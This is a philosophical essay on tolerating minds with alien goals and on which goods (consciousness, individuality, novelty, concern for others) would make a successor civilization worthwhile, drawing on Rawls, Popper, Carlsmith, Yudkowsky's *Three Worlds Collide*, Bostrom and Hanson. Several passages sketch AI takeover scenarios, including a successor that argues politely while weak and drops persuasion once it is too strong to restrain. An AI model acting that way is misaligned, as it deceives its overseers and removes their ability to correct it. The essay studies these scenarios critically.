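Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't cover the other cases. Paperclippers who want a factory on an inhabited patch of desert may be indifferent to the inhabitants rather than malicious, so his rule would still count what they want. He also preferred to count what people would want if they knew all the facts and reasoned carefully, but a paperclipper could know everything and still want paperclips.

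Kant asked less of us, holding that we should make other people's ends our own, as far as we can, provided they are not immoral. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that we may decline to give people what they think will make them happy if we disagree, unless they have a right to it. He also denied that we can benefit people by forcing gifts on them that fit our idea of happiness and not theirs, except in the case of young children and the insane. Applied to the peaceful paperclippers, this lets us refuse to work in their factories and lets them refuse our improvements. However, Kant was thinking of beings who can set their own ends and recognize duties to others, and a mind with a single fixed goal might not qualify.

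### What human kindness consists in

So far we have mostly asked how people should treat creatures with strange goals. In 2023, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, two AI alignment researchers, disagreed about how humans actually would treat them. Their argument grew out of a dispute over whether AIs would be kind to humans, but it depended on what human kindness is.

Christiano thinks humans care at least a little about weaker creatures getting what they want. Respecting another's preferences usually includes considering their autonomy and self-determination, so he doesn't mean that we would grant every passing wish. The amounts he has in mind are tiny, perhaps a millionth of our resources or less.

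Soares doubted even this. He asked what people would do if they could satisfy the preferences of all fish for five dollars. He said he might pay, but would rather spend the same five dollars satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people would likewise teach young alien civilizations the meaning of friendship rather than fulfill their desires or leave them alone to mature. In his view, people can fail to spend even a millionth of their resources on giving creatures what they want, because there is nearly always a similar option that people like better.

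Christiano replied that ordinary people would ask the creatures they were trying to help, and would try a different plan if the creatures hated the first one. He conceded that some utilitarians might, without thinking it through, "help" humanity in a way that most humans would consider as bad as being murdered, but he thought this was peculiar to utilitarians. He imagined members of a weaker species wondering whether approaching humans would kill them all. One hopes that the humans care just enough to let the species carry on with a tiny share of the universe. Another, whom Christiano thought mistaken, is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about the species' society and will transform it into something its members would find as bad as death.

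Soares then described a subtler danger. If the aliens' preferences were somewhat inconsistent, they might approve each step of the help and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He mentioned teenagers who would permanently commit to foolish philosophies if they had the power. He thought that even well-meaning humans would find it hard to give aliens power and wisdom in the right order. Another participant in the discussion replied that anyone worried about ruining the aliens could just leave them alone. Leaving them alone is safe enough for the aliens unless they badly need help.

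The fish example is weaker than it appears, because both options satisfy the fish. Someone who picks the option with friendship could still give the fish's preferences plenty of weight, just as someone who prefers a meal that is both healthy and tasty can still care about taste. To make his case, Soares would need an example in which the creatures understand friendship and refuse it, and people impose it anyway. He would also need to rule out that people do this because they expect the creatures to be grateful later, since that would be a mistake about what the creatures want, not a lack of concern for it.

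It also matters how the "teaching" is done. Pettit has argued that we respect people by offering them reasons, instead of producing beliefs in them by any means that work. On this account, humans could respect aliens by describing friendship to them, showing them how it works and letting them decide for themselves. Rewiring the aliens while they slept would not respect them, even if it made them excellent friends. Nobody can offer reasons to a fish, so anyone who wanted to change fish would have to do it without their agreement. People might be willing to do this to fish but not to a civilization that could respond to reasons.

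Christiano needs evidence that people consult the weak, especially when the weak can't make trouble for them. The historical record is mixed. In Canada and elsewhere, officials and churches took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools, and many of those responsible believed they were passing on a better way of life. They could have asked the parents, and often they knew what the parents would say. This is much closer to Soares's prediction than to Christiano's. But Canada's government apologized for the schools in 2008, and since 1987 Brazil has had a policy of not initiating contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon. These cases all involve humans, and they may be better evidence of what people approve of after a disaster than of what they will do when they next have the power.

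If Soares is right about human kindness, humans would welcome strange minds mainly as students and be pleased with them to the extent that they came to value friendship, whereas on Christiano's view humans would be at least slightly pleased to see them get what they had wanted all along. Even if Christiano is right, paperclips could still seem a poor use of a galaxy, because people can care a little about what someone wants and much more about something else. Long reflection might also make people more like one description or the other, and neither man's examples show which.

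## Where tolerance of other minds' ends stops

Someone who keeps paperclips in a garage is easy to tolerate because the paperclips harm nobody and the garage limits how many there can be. Other minds could have ends that are harder to tolerate. Some ends harm others. Some include stopping everyone else from living as they choose, so people who tolerate them may be helping to abolish tolerance. Some are harmless but have no stopping point, so a mind that pursues them peacefully could still end up using nearly everything there is.

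### Aliens who eat their children

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate some points about metaethics and rational conduct. A human ship investigating an exploding star meets two alien species that have come to do the same. One of them eats its children. The crew call these aliens Babyeaters, but we learn in the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, that the children are closer to preteens than babies. They have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest while the adults eat them. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom about one survives.

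The Babyeaters aren't monsters in other respects. They love their children, and they think overcoming this love is the noblest sacrifice anyone can make. Their ancestors took up farming early and kept the tribe's young together in pens, but couldn't grow enough food for all of them. Tribes that culled the young raised stronger survivors, and they punished any parent who hid a child. The species' sense of honor and friendship grew out of this practice, and its word for "good" literally means eating children. The Babyeaters could now alter themselves to have one child each, but choose not to. They finished adopting the scientific method by killing everyone who rejected it, and they haven't fought a war since.

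The Babyeaters' tradition is about as sincere and central to their culture as a tradition can be, but the humans still can't accept it. Their leader, Akon, says that they don't want to exterminate the Babyeaters or leave them alone. They would like to respect the species' choices, but the children are unwilling victims who don't share them. If the humans rescued the children, the rescued children would grow up wanting to eat their own. Persuasion also looks dangerous, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness. The ship's psychologist expects that they would hunt themselves to extinction if they became convinced they had done something so terrible.

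Carlsmith points out that when people override someone's privacy or a country's borders, they often do it to stop a worse violation inside. Many people think genocide can justify intervention in a sovereign state, for example. He expects the same issue to arise with digital minds once people can create suffering on a home computer, since owning the computer won't make the suffering a private matter.

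On this view, the Babyeaters lose their claim to be left alone because of what they do to the children. It isn't enough that humans find their values repulsive. So the humans may use the force they need to save the children, but they may not replace the rest of Babyeater life with something they like better. Carlsmith notes that the humans in the story look for ways to save the children while preserving the culture.

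### The kindest invaders

The other alien species, the Superhappies, have eliminated suffering among themselves and feel other creatures' pain as their own. They are far more advanced than humans and can't understand why we still permit bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. They are especially upset about human children, who never chose to live with these things. Akon had just made much the same complaint about the Babyeaters.

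The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious. Humans would give up pain and other unhappiness. The Superhappies would take up human interests such as art and humor. Both they and the humans would start eating infants that had never been conscious, so that some of the Babyeaters' values would survive in everyone. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies decide to change them anyway. In one ending, humanity accepts the offer. In the other, which Yudkowsky titled the "True Ending", crew members blow up the sun of a human colony to cut off the route to Earth, and most of the colony's 15 billion inhabitants can't escape in time.

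Some readers of *Three Worlds Collide* thought that living without pain didn't sound bad enough to justify all those deaths. The story's analysis page on the fan wiki All The Tropes argues that the plot undermines the message. People usually dislike the idea of engineered pleasure because they imagine a life cut off from friends, discovery and the outside world. The Superhappies have friends, make new things and were curious enough to come and see the star. By human standards they may be flourishing, though a reader who thinks so can still object to their plans for everyone else.

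But if humans should be allowed to stop the Babyeaters, it is hard to see why the Superhappies should not be allowed to stop humans. An obvious answer is that being eaten is much worse than a broken heart. The Superhappies would agree, but deny that heartbreak is minor enough to ignore.

We could also ask what the victims would say. Nearly all human children grow up, and they can then tell us whether they wish someone had made them incapable of pain. Adult Babyeaters also approve of the way they grew up, but they are the one in a hundred who survived it, and the others died protesting. A Superhappy might reply that human adults accept pain only because they are used to it. That may be true, but the Superhappies' own view of pain could equally come from being used to pleasure.

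The remedies differ as well. To save the Babyeaters' children, the humans need only stop adults from harming others. The Superhappies also want to change adults whose suffering affects only themselves and who would rather stay as they are. Liberals reject meddling preferences of this kind. The Superhappies have a better case for changing children. We would think badly of parents who could prevent a child's toothache and didn't bother, and it isn't obvious why other pain should be different, unless children need it to develop properly. A milder proposal would be to switch off pain in childhood and let adults decide whether to turn it on.

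### Minds that would not tolerate us

In nearly all of the Babyeaters' science fiction, the aliens eat their children too. In the few stories where they don't, the heroes have to exterminate them. The humans therefore have reason to wonder whether the Babyeaters would tolerate *them*.

The philosopher Karl Popper called this problem the paradox of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates even people who are prepared to destroy tolerance by force, they may succeed. Popper thought it would be unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people sometimes cite him as if he wanted to silence anyone who held them. He wanted to keep force in reserve for people who reject argument altogether and teach their followers to answer it with fists or pistols.

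In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the liberal philosopher John Rawls argued that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he thought others may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls expected this to be rare. People who benefit from a just constitution tend to become attached to it, so he thought an intolerant sect living under one would probably become more tolerant.

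Under this rule, the humans can't act against the Babyeaters just because of a few bloodthirsty stories. The Babyeaters have a much weaker ship, and they greeted the humans with their defenses down and a huge gift of information, so any case for force has to rest on the harm to the children.

Rawls's rule is harder to apply to a successor. He recognized that a sect might be so strong at the start, or grow so fast, that it would have no time to become attached to liberty, and he thought philosophy alone couldn't settle what to do in that case. This is close to the case that worries people about advanced AI, which could copy itself much faster than any sect can win converts. Rawls also relied on human psychology, and an artificial mind might be protected by fair laws for a century without becoming loyal to them.

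Popper's test has a similar weakness. A mind might argue politely while it was weak and stop once it no longer needed to persuade anyone, so it would fail the test only when it was too late for the result to matter.

While the successor is weak, people may have little evidence that it is dangerous, and Rawls doesn't let them restrict it on suspicion alone. By the time they have good evidence, it may be too strong to restrain. They could relax the rule and act on weaker evidence when a mistake would be irreversible. This is somewhat reasonable, since Rawls's society can usually correct its errors later. But any majority frightened by a fast-growing minority could use the same argument, as majorities often have in the past.

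The problem is less severe before anyone builds the successor. Rawls was writing about people who already exist and have liberties to lose. If we decline to create a mind, we don't take away its liberty, so we can be much choosier about which minds to create than about which to tolerate. As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky mainly advises against creating AIs that are moral patients with values very different from ours until we are much readier. Carlsmith agrees but fears that we will need a better plan. If we do end up sharing the world with such AIs, he thinks a difference in values won't by itself justify denying them influence. He would treat AIs that peacefully make paperclips very differently from ones that want to murder or torture people or keep conscious slaves.

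A society could also adopt limits that apply to everyone. It might forbid any person, company or machine to control certain weapons, or to own more than some share of the world's computing power. It could then protect itself without first deciding who was intolerant. But everyone would have to live under limits strict enough to stop the most dangerous mind.

### Decent neighbors and outlaws

A successor might be more like a foreign country than a sect. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that a liberal people should tolerate some foreign societies that aren't liberal. A people he called *decent* might have an official religion and reserve high office for its followers, but it has no aggressive aims, respects basic human rights, has a legal system based on an idea of the common good, and consults its members before important decisions. Rawls thought liberal peoples should treat decent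 ones as equals and not pressure them to become liberal.

*Outlaw states*, by contrast, violate human rights or are willing to go to war to advance their own interests. Liberal and decent peoples needn't tolerate these states. They may defend themselves and, if the abuses are grave enough, intervene to protect the people who live there.

A society of peaceful paperclippers could count as decent in Rawls's sense, even though it values odd things, if it consulted its members and kept no slaves. The Babyeaters are harder to place because they are peaceful and take their laws very seriously, but they kill most of their children, which plainly fails to respect the right to life. The Superhappies respect life but are willing to invade their neighbors to improve them. Rawls would not allow a war to reform a decent people, even if the invaders were kind.

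The Superhappies could object to Rawls's short list of rights, which includes life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and equal treatment under the law. If the list also included freedom from pain, humans would be the outlaws. Rawls kept it short so that human societies with different religions and traditions could all accept it. He had no reason to consider whether a species that had abolished suffering could accept it.

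He also assumed that no single outlaw would be stronger than everyone else combined. Decent and liberal peoples can put pressure on an outlaw by refusing to trade with it or admit it to their institutions, but an overwhelmingly powerful successor might not need either. Carlsmith acknowledges that the practical benefits of liberal norms often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. Yudkowsky typically imagines a future in which either humans or AIs with other values hold all the power. Carlsmith is less sure, and thinks there may be important earlier stages when neither side can overrule the other. AIs might then prefer a fair arrangement that includes them to a fight. If he is right, humans would do well to make their offer at that stage. An agreement wouldn't guarantee anything once the balance of power had shifted, but it would give the AIs a reason to cooperate until then.

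### Harmless ends that never run out

A successor might harm nobody and tolerate everybody, but always want more. One example is Carlsmith's law-abiding sect of humans who like paperclips, which comes to control most of the future by entirely fair means. Its members are more open about their political influence than many of their rivals.

The example separates two fears that people often combine when they worry about AIs with the "wrong values". One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will determine what happens to the rest of the universe and fill it with things of no value. A paperclip maximizer would do all of this, whereas the sect would only fill the universe with paperclips.

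Whether a group is attacking others affects what they may do to stop it. Carlsmith argues that if five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill them all if that is the only way to survive. But if you are dying and can reach the hospital in time only by driving over five people in the road, you may not do it. In both cases five people would die to save one, but only the intruders are attacking you. A successor that tried to kill us would be like the intruders, and we could use force against it that would normally be wrong. That justification doesn't apply to the sect, because it isn't attacking anyone.

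He thinks the contest with the sect is more like a race between two countries to settle uninhabited territory. He admits that the comparison comes uncomfortably close to colonialism, and stresses how much depends on the territory really being uninhabited. He also warns that the more differences in values we treat as grounds for violence, the more we will get either violence or a world where everyone shares the same values.

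The catastrophic waste he fears could extend to roughly twenty billion galaxies, the number within reach according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

We can call something a catastrophe and still deny that we may use force to prevent it. We often think this way on a smaller scale. If a brilliant composer gives up music to watch television, her friends may beg her to reconsider, but they may not force her to compose. The stakes are enormously higher when galaxies are involved, and some people will think that high enough stakes override the rule against force. Carlsmith doesn't say exactly how high they would have to be, but he does say that a rule with such an exception is vulnerable to anyone with a grand enough plan for the universe.

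Competition is also not always as gentle as in his example. He notes that many human and animal lineages have died out for lack of land, and that most wars have been about land. In a footnote, he imagines a world in which every conscious being eventually dies, loses its property or is outcompeted, though no one breaks a law or a basic moral rule. So if we tolerate every end that harms nobody directly, we may still allow a process that leaves no one to benefit from that tolerance.

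### Who gets there first

The economist Robin Hanson has given reasons to expect something like this race in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he modeled how colonists would spread between stars. It might seem impossible to predict the behavior of advanced civilizations, since we know so little about their technology and preferences. Hanson's answer was that selection can do some of the work:

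- Colonists who reach a star system can use its resources to live there or to launch ships to other systems.
- They differ in how much they devote to launching ships, and in how fast and far the ships go.
- The ones who spread best reach the next systems first, and their descendants inherit their habits.
- After many rounds, the frontier belongs to whoever was best at reaching it, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

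A small advantage can be decisive in this process even if nobody attacks or robs anyone. Suppose two groups leave the same star in every direction, one at half the speed of light and the other ten percent faster, and each owns whatever it reaches first. The faster group gets almost all of the universe, because it arrives first at every distant star. If the other group was slower because it spent time writing poetry, poetry could disappear from most of the universe even though nobody objected to it.

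Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) took up a larger version of the problem in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Humans seem to have appeared early. Many stars will last far longer than the universe has existed, and by their calculations most advanced life ought to arise later than ours, under a wide range of assumptions. They suggest this is because expanding civilizations fill regions and prevent others from evolving there, so any species in an untouched region must have come early.

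The model has three parameters: how often these civilizations appear, how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time, and how fast they expand. By the model's estimates, such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe by volume, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

The exact figures deserve little weight, because nobody has seen one of these civilizations and the estimates depend on accepting this explanation of why we are early. It matters more here that an expanding civilization can prevent others from ever existing. This doesn't violate their rights, as most people understand rights, since they never come into being. Someone who cares only about rights violations would find nothing wrong with it, but it might greatly disappoint someone who hopes for a universe with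 many kinds of mind.

However, groups that expand fast can still have worthwhile ends. Colonists who love poetry could spread as quickly as anyone else and start writing once they had secured enough galaxies. Selection favors groups that are good at spreading, and such groups could have many different ultimate goals. The poets would have to stay patient for millions of years and preserve their love of poetry while they copied themselves from star to star. A group that cared only about spreading wouldn't have this difficulty. The size of this advantage depends on how reliably advanced minds can preserve their values, which we can't learn from either model.

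Perhaps unlimited expansion does violate a moral limit. John Locke thought people could come to own unclaimed land by working on it, but that they should leave "enough, and as good" for others. A group that wants every available galaxy can't do that. In Carlsmith's example, everyone else keeps plenty of room by present standards, so they have enough to live on, but nothing as good as what the sect takes.

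If Locke's condition is reasonable, a tolerant society could limit how much of the universe any one group may claim. The same limit would apply to those who wanted to fill the galaxies with cathedrals and those who wanted to fill them with paperclips, so it wouldn't punish anyone for their ends. But the society would have to agree on the limit early, because nobody can catch settlers who have a head start at close to the speed of light. It would also need an authority able to stop every group that tried to leave without permission, and that authority would itself be a serious danger to anyone with unpopular ends.

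### Whose line is it?

The liberal line permits strange ends but forbids murder, slavery and theft. Someone might object that this line is just another human preference, so enforcing it imposes our values on other minds even if we call it tolerance.

Carlsmith largely concedes the point. He says that liberalism isn't fully neutral, and that we probably have to rely on specifically human values, or at least not fully universal ones, to decide where tolerance should stop.

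The Babyeaters certainly wouldn't draw the line where we do. They use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy", and their typical example of a criminal is a parent who spares a child. The Superhappies have a concept of harm closer to ours, but they don't seem to think that a person's own pain is that person's business. Yudkowsky invented both species to disagree with us, so they aren't evidence about what real aliens or AIs would think. They do show that a species could be cooperative, honest and peaceful without accepting the human view of what belongs to whom.

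Carlsmith gives one reason to hope for some agreement. Humans didn't acquire their taste for niceness by pure chance. Groups whose members respect one another's boundaries waste less on fighting, and free societies attract talented people, such as the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the American atomic bomb instead of for the Nazis. Other minds that had to live among equals might learn similar lessons, but a successor that never had equals wouldn't need to.

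The objection has little force if the question is what human standards would endorse, which already assumes the standards are human. People can consistently welcome paperclip collectors, stop anyone who eats children and regret a universe full of paperclips, all by their own values. But they can't expect a successor to agree just because it is intelligent. Carlsmith suggests that in the future Yudkowsky fears, only power or ethics could protect a boundary. Once humans no longer had the power, their backyards would be safe only if the successor cared about such boundaries too.

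## Which goods a successor civilization would need

We can tolerate a civilization of paperclip collectors without being glad that it exists. To find out which goods would make us glad, we can imagine an alien civilization that seems clearly worthwhile, remove one good while changing as little else as possible, and see whether it still seems worthwhile.

Suppose a distant galaxy has a thousand worlds whose inhabitants live in the upper clouds of giant planets and think with electric currents. They quarrel, study the stars, fall into something like love, and compose patterns of lightning that others travel for years to see. They have never heard of us. Most people would think it a great loss if these cloud people painlessly vanished, leaving only the clouds. This report calls a civilization worthwhile if its disappearance would be a loss of that sort. This is a lower bar than the one for replacing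 humanity, since we could be very glad that the cloud people exist and still not want them to have Earth.

The test brings out present human standards, and only roughly, because people disagree about strange cases and a change of wording can sway them.

We might not need to insist on some goods, because a capable agent would acquire them whatever its goals. A paperclip maximizer, for example, needs knowledge to find steel. But an agent that has a good only as a means to something else will drop it when it finds a more efficient method, and what it had may never have been quite the good we cared about.

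### Consciousness

Without consciousness, the cloud people would still compose their lightning and travel to see it, but they would experience nothing. Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, admits that consciousness is a fuzzy idea but says erasing it from the universe forever would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss." Yudkowsky imagines a similar case in *Value is Fragile*, in which an agent makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He isn't sure such an agent is possible, but he thinks a universe without witnesses might as well not exist.

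The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an economy might get there in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He starts with uploads, which are digital copies of human minds:

- An upload that needs arithmetic finds it cheaper to buy time on a specialized arithmetic module than to do the work itself.
- Uploads go on to hire modules for language, and then for decisions about their own lives.
- Those who insist on doing everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out to more efficient competitors.
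- In the end the economy may consist of modules dealing with other modules, with no complete minds left.

Such a society could be far richer and more intricate than ours and contain nobody whose welfare mattered. Bostrom calls it "uninhabited." It disturbs him because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because it runs on silicon. He points out that we already treat some complex things as having no welfare of their own. We close down corporations that no longer serve anyone, and we don't think a neurosurgeon harms a module of the brain by removing it to help the rest. He presents the scenario as a possibility, to challenge people who trust evolution to keep producing better forms of life. He also concedes that the most efficient bundle of modules might be about the size of a human mind.

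Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, doubts that consciousness deserves this central place. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, he argues that consciousness may be neither sufficient nor necessary for a being to deserve moral consideration. He supports the first claim with an example from a paper by Andrew Lee, in which a simple creature fixed to the sea floor experiences only an occasional faint brightness. It feels no pleasure or pain and wants nothing. Mogensen is inclined to think it deserves no more moral consideration than an otherwise identical creature that experiences nothing.

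He argues from desire that consciousness may not be necessary for welfare. A being that really wants something seems to be better off when it gets it and worse off when it doesn't. Real desires may require emotions, which would rule out a chess program that "wants" to win. But he sees some reasons to think emotions could occur without consciousness, in which case an unconscious being could have welfare.

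Carlsmith also doubts that consciousness is the right test, partly because he thinks our concept of it is confused. He adds that norms of tolerance developed largely to help agents cooperate, which they can do whether or not they feel anything. He tentatively suggests considering instead how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have made a good partner in other circumstances.

However, both men are mainly discussing what we would owe to such minds. We could owe it to the unconscious cloud people not to wreck their worlds and still see nothing in those worlds to be glad of. Carlsmith explicitly limits his argument about cooperation to what we would owe. Mogensen's argument about desire is the more serious challenge, because if unconscious beings can be better off, their galaxy contains benefits to them as well as moral claims on us. Anyone who is pleased when others get what they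 want would have some reason to be pleased.

The unvisited forest is another awkward case, because someone who values a forest that nobody will ever see could value the unconscious cloud people in the same way, for their intricacy or the beauty of the lightning. She would regret the loss of a remarkable thing, but she couldn't be sorry *for* anyone. If a flourishing civilization is one whose members have good lives, most people will probably require them to be conscious, unless arguments like Mogensen's persuade them that an unconscious life can go well.

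It's hard to say whether a capable agent would be conscious by default. Alexander thinks that if we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few of the useful ways to process information produce it. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and current AIs have nothing like them. Human brains are conscious, but a machine might do whatever consciousness does for us by some other method.

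There may be no fact about whether a silicon civilization feels pain. Mogensen imagines a man who sees fuzzy shapes on a distant mountainside every morning and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes are deer. One day scientists send out a robot deer that looks the same from his cabin, and he has the same thought. This time the thought may be neither true nor false, because he never decided whether "one of those" meant deer or anything that looked like deer from his cabin. Our concept of a feeling such as pain may be just as unspecific about whether it refers to a state of the nervous system or to a more abstract pattern of computation. If so, the removal test might give no result for silicon civilizations, the successors we are most likely to build.

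### Distinct individuals

Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if there were clearly many distinct individuals among them. One reason to agree is that several other goods, such as giving presents and arguing with someone, need at least two people.

If the cloud people merged into one vast mind that kept all their memories, pleasures and interest in the stars, most of us could call that mind lonely or incomplete and still be very sorry to see it disappear. Theologians have long disagreed about a similar case. Jewish and Muslim thinkers have mostly held that God was alone before the creation and lacked nothing. Richard of Saint Victor, a twelfth-century Christian, argued that perfect goodness includes love for someone else, so God must be more than one person. But even his argument shows only that a solitary mind would be imperfect, which doesn't rule out its disappearance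 being a great loss.

A mind spread across the Milky Way would have to let its distant parts make their own decisions. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so one side could wait 200,000 years for the other to answer a question. But parts that decide separately aren't necessarily separate individuals. The paperclip maximizer in Alexander's pessimistic story has many centers because of this delay, all with the same goal. Alexander notes that there are already millions of instances of models such as GPT, but he isn't sure whether a group of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. To be individuals in the sense people care about, they would probably need their own memories and wishes, so that copying one would not make up for losing another.

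### Novelty

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all of human morality but no boredom. It finds one extremely good experience and replays it forever. In our galaxy, the cloud people would work out the best possible evening and then repeat it every night, with exactly the same thoughts. Yudkowsky expects us to find such a future so dull that we wouldn't mourn its loss.

Repetition alone doesn't make a life worthless. Under Saint Benedict's rule, monks sing all 150 psalms every week, and a monk may do this contentedly for fifty years. His life still contains some variety, and he may understand a psalm better at seventy than he did at twenty, so pain provides a stronger counterexample. If someone had to live through an identical day of torture a million times, with no memory of the previous days, we wouldn't say that only the first day mattered. It is then odd to say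 that a million identical evenings of happiness are worth no more than one. We might still want more for the cloud people, but a person who values happiness for its own sake would be sorry to see even their repeated evening end.

Even if boredom evolved in humans because it was useful, a successful successor might not have it. Humans keep wanting novelty after it stops being useful, but Yudkowsky argues that an agent with a fixed goal explores only as long as exploring serves that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has tried ten machines. The best makes nine tons of paperclips an hour, and the maximizer knows for certain that none of the others can make more than eight. Each hour spent on another machine would produce at least one ton less and no useful information, so it runs the best machine forever.

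Some of his critics answer that competition would prevent a mind from settling down like this, because rivals keep changing the world and everyone has to keep learning. They say that animals that have to learn a lot, such as parrots and dogs, suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders apparently don't mind waiting. This argument is fairly good for a crowded galaxy, but it doesn't apply to a single mind that has already defeated its rivals. Competition also rewards only useful changes, and working on these can be progress without being what most people would call adventure. Bostrom imagines workers who spend their lives on drab, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

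### Contact with reality

Next, suppose each of the cloud people lives in a private dream. They feel that they have made an important discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, though none of this has happened. Yudkowsky says such a mind has become its own experience machine, after a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. Nozick's machine can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank, and many people say they wouldn't plug in.

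Their refusal may partly reflect attachment to the lives they already have. If you learned today that you had always been in the tank, and that your family was part of the program, you might not want to leave right away. But few people would be indifferent to the news, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel.

A shared virtual world is a much better candidate for a worthwhile civilization. The cloud people could abandon their planets for simulated mountains and still have real friends, because other minds would share the simulation. They could also prove real theorems and break real promises. So successors don't need to live among physical objects. In his short list of goods in *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky asks only that enjoyable experiences be bound to something besides a sequence of pleasant inner feelings, and the shared world easily meets that condition.

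The private dreamers fail this test, but their civilization may not be worthless. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, sees nothing missing. Other people may pity the dreamers and still think it would be terrible to switch them off.

Almost any agent needs accurate beliefs to act safely. A captain who is wrong about the position of a star, for example, may fly into it. But a civilization can survive if only those who run it have accurate beliefs. One well-informed caretaker could keep ten billion dreamers safe and deceived for as long as their sun lasted, and the civilization would then have detailed knowledge of the galaxy that none of the dreamers shared.

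### Concern for others

If the cloud people lose all concern for one another, they may still honor contracts, because others soon stop trading with cheats. But when one falls ill, the others leave it to die unless they think it will probably recover and repay them. Many people would find this civilization horrible, even if its lightning were brilliant.

But removing the cloud people's concern for one another also changed a second thing, because their sick now suffer without help. Most octopuses live mainly alone, so we can separate the two changes by imagining highly intelligent octopuses that explore their reefs, enjoy mathematics and rarely meet. They don't care about one another, and none of them ever needs care. Their lives contain no love, which seems a pity, but it is hard to think those lives worthless. The cloud people horrify us because they are indifferent to someone who needs them.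 Concern therefore seems necessary in any civilization whose members can be hurt and can't always help themselves, which includes nearly every civilization we can realistically imagine.

Self-interest can produce a good deal of cooperation among agents of similar power, but it gives no reason to look after someone who will never be useful again. Real affection might survive because it makes an agent more trustworthy, which may be part of why humans have it. But Bostrom points out that lenders already prefer bank statements to designer suits, and that advanced minds might let auditors inspect them directly. An auditor could then certify that an agent would keep its agreements, so nobody would need the agent to be fond of its partners.

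### Art and curiosity

Alexander says that some intellectual pursuits arise from any goal. Even a paperclip maximizer will study physics to build better paperclip machines. But it will stop when more physics no longer helps, and it has no use for a beautiful proof about numbers that never come up in manufacturing. Curiosity is the desire to know such things even when they serve no other goal.

A successor civilization seems less certain to have art. Alexander suggests that much of it may come from the drive to show off, which AIs with a different sort of individuality might lack. Music may be a spandrel, a by-product of other features of the brain. If so, we can't expect minds with a different design to have it.

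Bostrom considers the more hopeful theory that art and play would survive because they are ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is hard to fake, since only a healthy bird can grow one, and a poem or a lavish party may likewise advertise its maker's qualities. He gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many displays in nature are for attracting mates, which advanced minds may not need if they reproduce by copying themselves. Second, auditors could provide the same information more efficiently. Third, the displays a future civilization used might not be worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their wealth.

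Alexander gives a gloomier version on his former blog, Slate Star Codex. He argues that if minds can edit themselves and must compete brutally to survive, they will remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. Hanson, who has debated this with him, thinks such a future might not be so bad. Alexander's conclusion depends on competition being that intense. A civilization with spare resources, or with rules that limit competition, could keep these things.

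Neither art nor curiosity seems to be required on its own. Some of the cloud people might never compose anything and simply watch natural storms with delight. Or they might have discovered everything, with nothing left to be curious about, and enjoy understanding it. We would want these civilizations to continue.

It's different if we remove art and curiosity along with everything else people do for its own sake. Bostrom's list of such activities includes jokes, dancing, sex, good food and sport. He imagines conscious workers who have lost all of these and only do drudgery. He calls their world "radically impoverished," and their lives might be so empty that we couldn't see what they were being kept alive for. We seem to need the successors to do or enjoy something for its own sake, and art and curiosity are two familiar examples of what that could be.

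### Freedom to choose one's ends

Suppose some earlier species designed the cloud people to polish moons, and they love the work and have never wanted to do anything else. The case resembles Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which rulers condition each class to be happy with its assigned work. Most readers find that society sinister even though its members seldom complain.

Border collies suggest a different verdict. Breeders made them want to herd sheep, and a collie at work seems about as happy as an animal can be. Few people would think its delight is worthless just because it didn't choose to enjoy herding. We might object to what the designers of the moon polishers did, especially if they only wanted clean moons, but the polishers' lives could still be well worth living.

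We also didn't choose most of our own ends. We don't decide to dislike pain or love our children, for example. Philosophers have still tried to say what kind of freedom we have, and Mogensen describes several of their answers. One view, inspired by Harry Frankfurt's work, is that an autonomous person has desires about her desires, as when a dieter wishes she didn't want chocolate cake. Other accounts add that her beliefs and wishes must be reasonably consistent, or that she must value things that really are valuable. On still other accounts, her autonomy depends on how she came to have her values. If someone sent tiny robots into her brain to give her new values, she might reflect on them carefully and still not be acting autonomously.

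Qureshi asked Mogensen whether this last condition rules out AIs, because developers shape their values by training. Mogensen said he didn't know. Training looks a lot like manipulation, but it may not be very different from the way parents raise children. If the universe is deterministic, causes from before we were born shaped us too, so a condition strict enough to rule out every trained AI might also rule out all humans.

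A more modest requirement would be that successors can think about their goals and change the ones they come to reject. For example, a successor that polishes moons should be able to stop if it grows tired of them.

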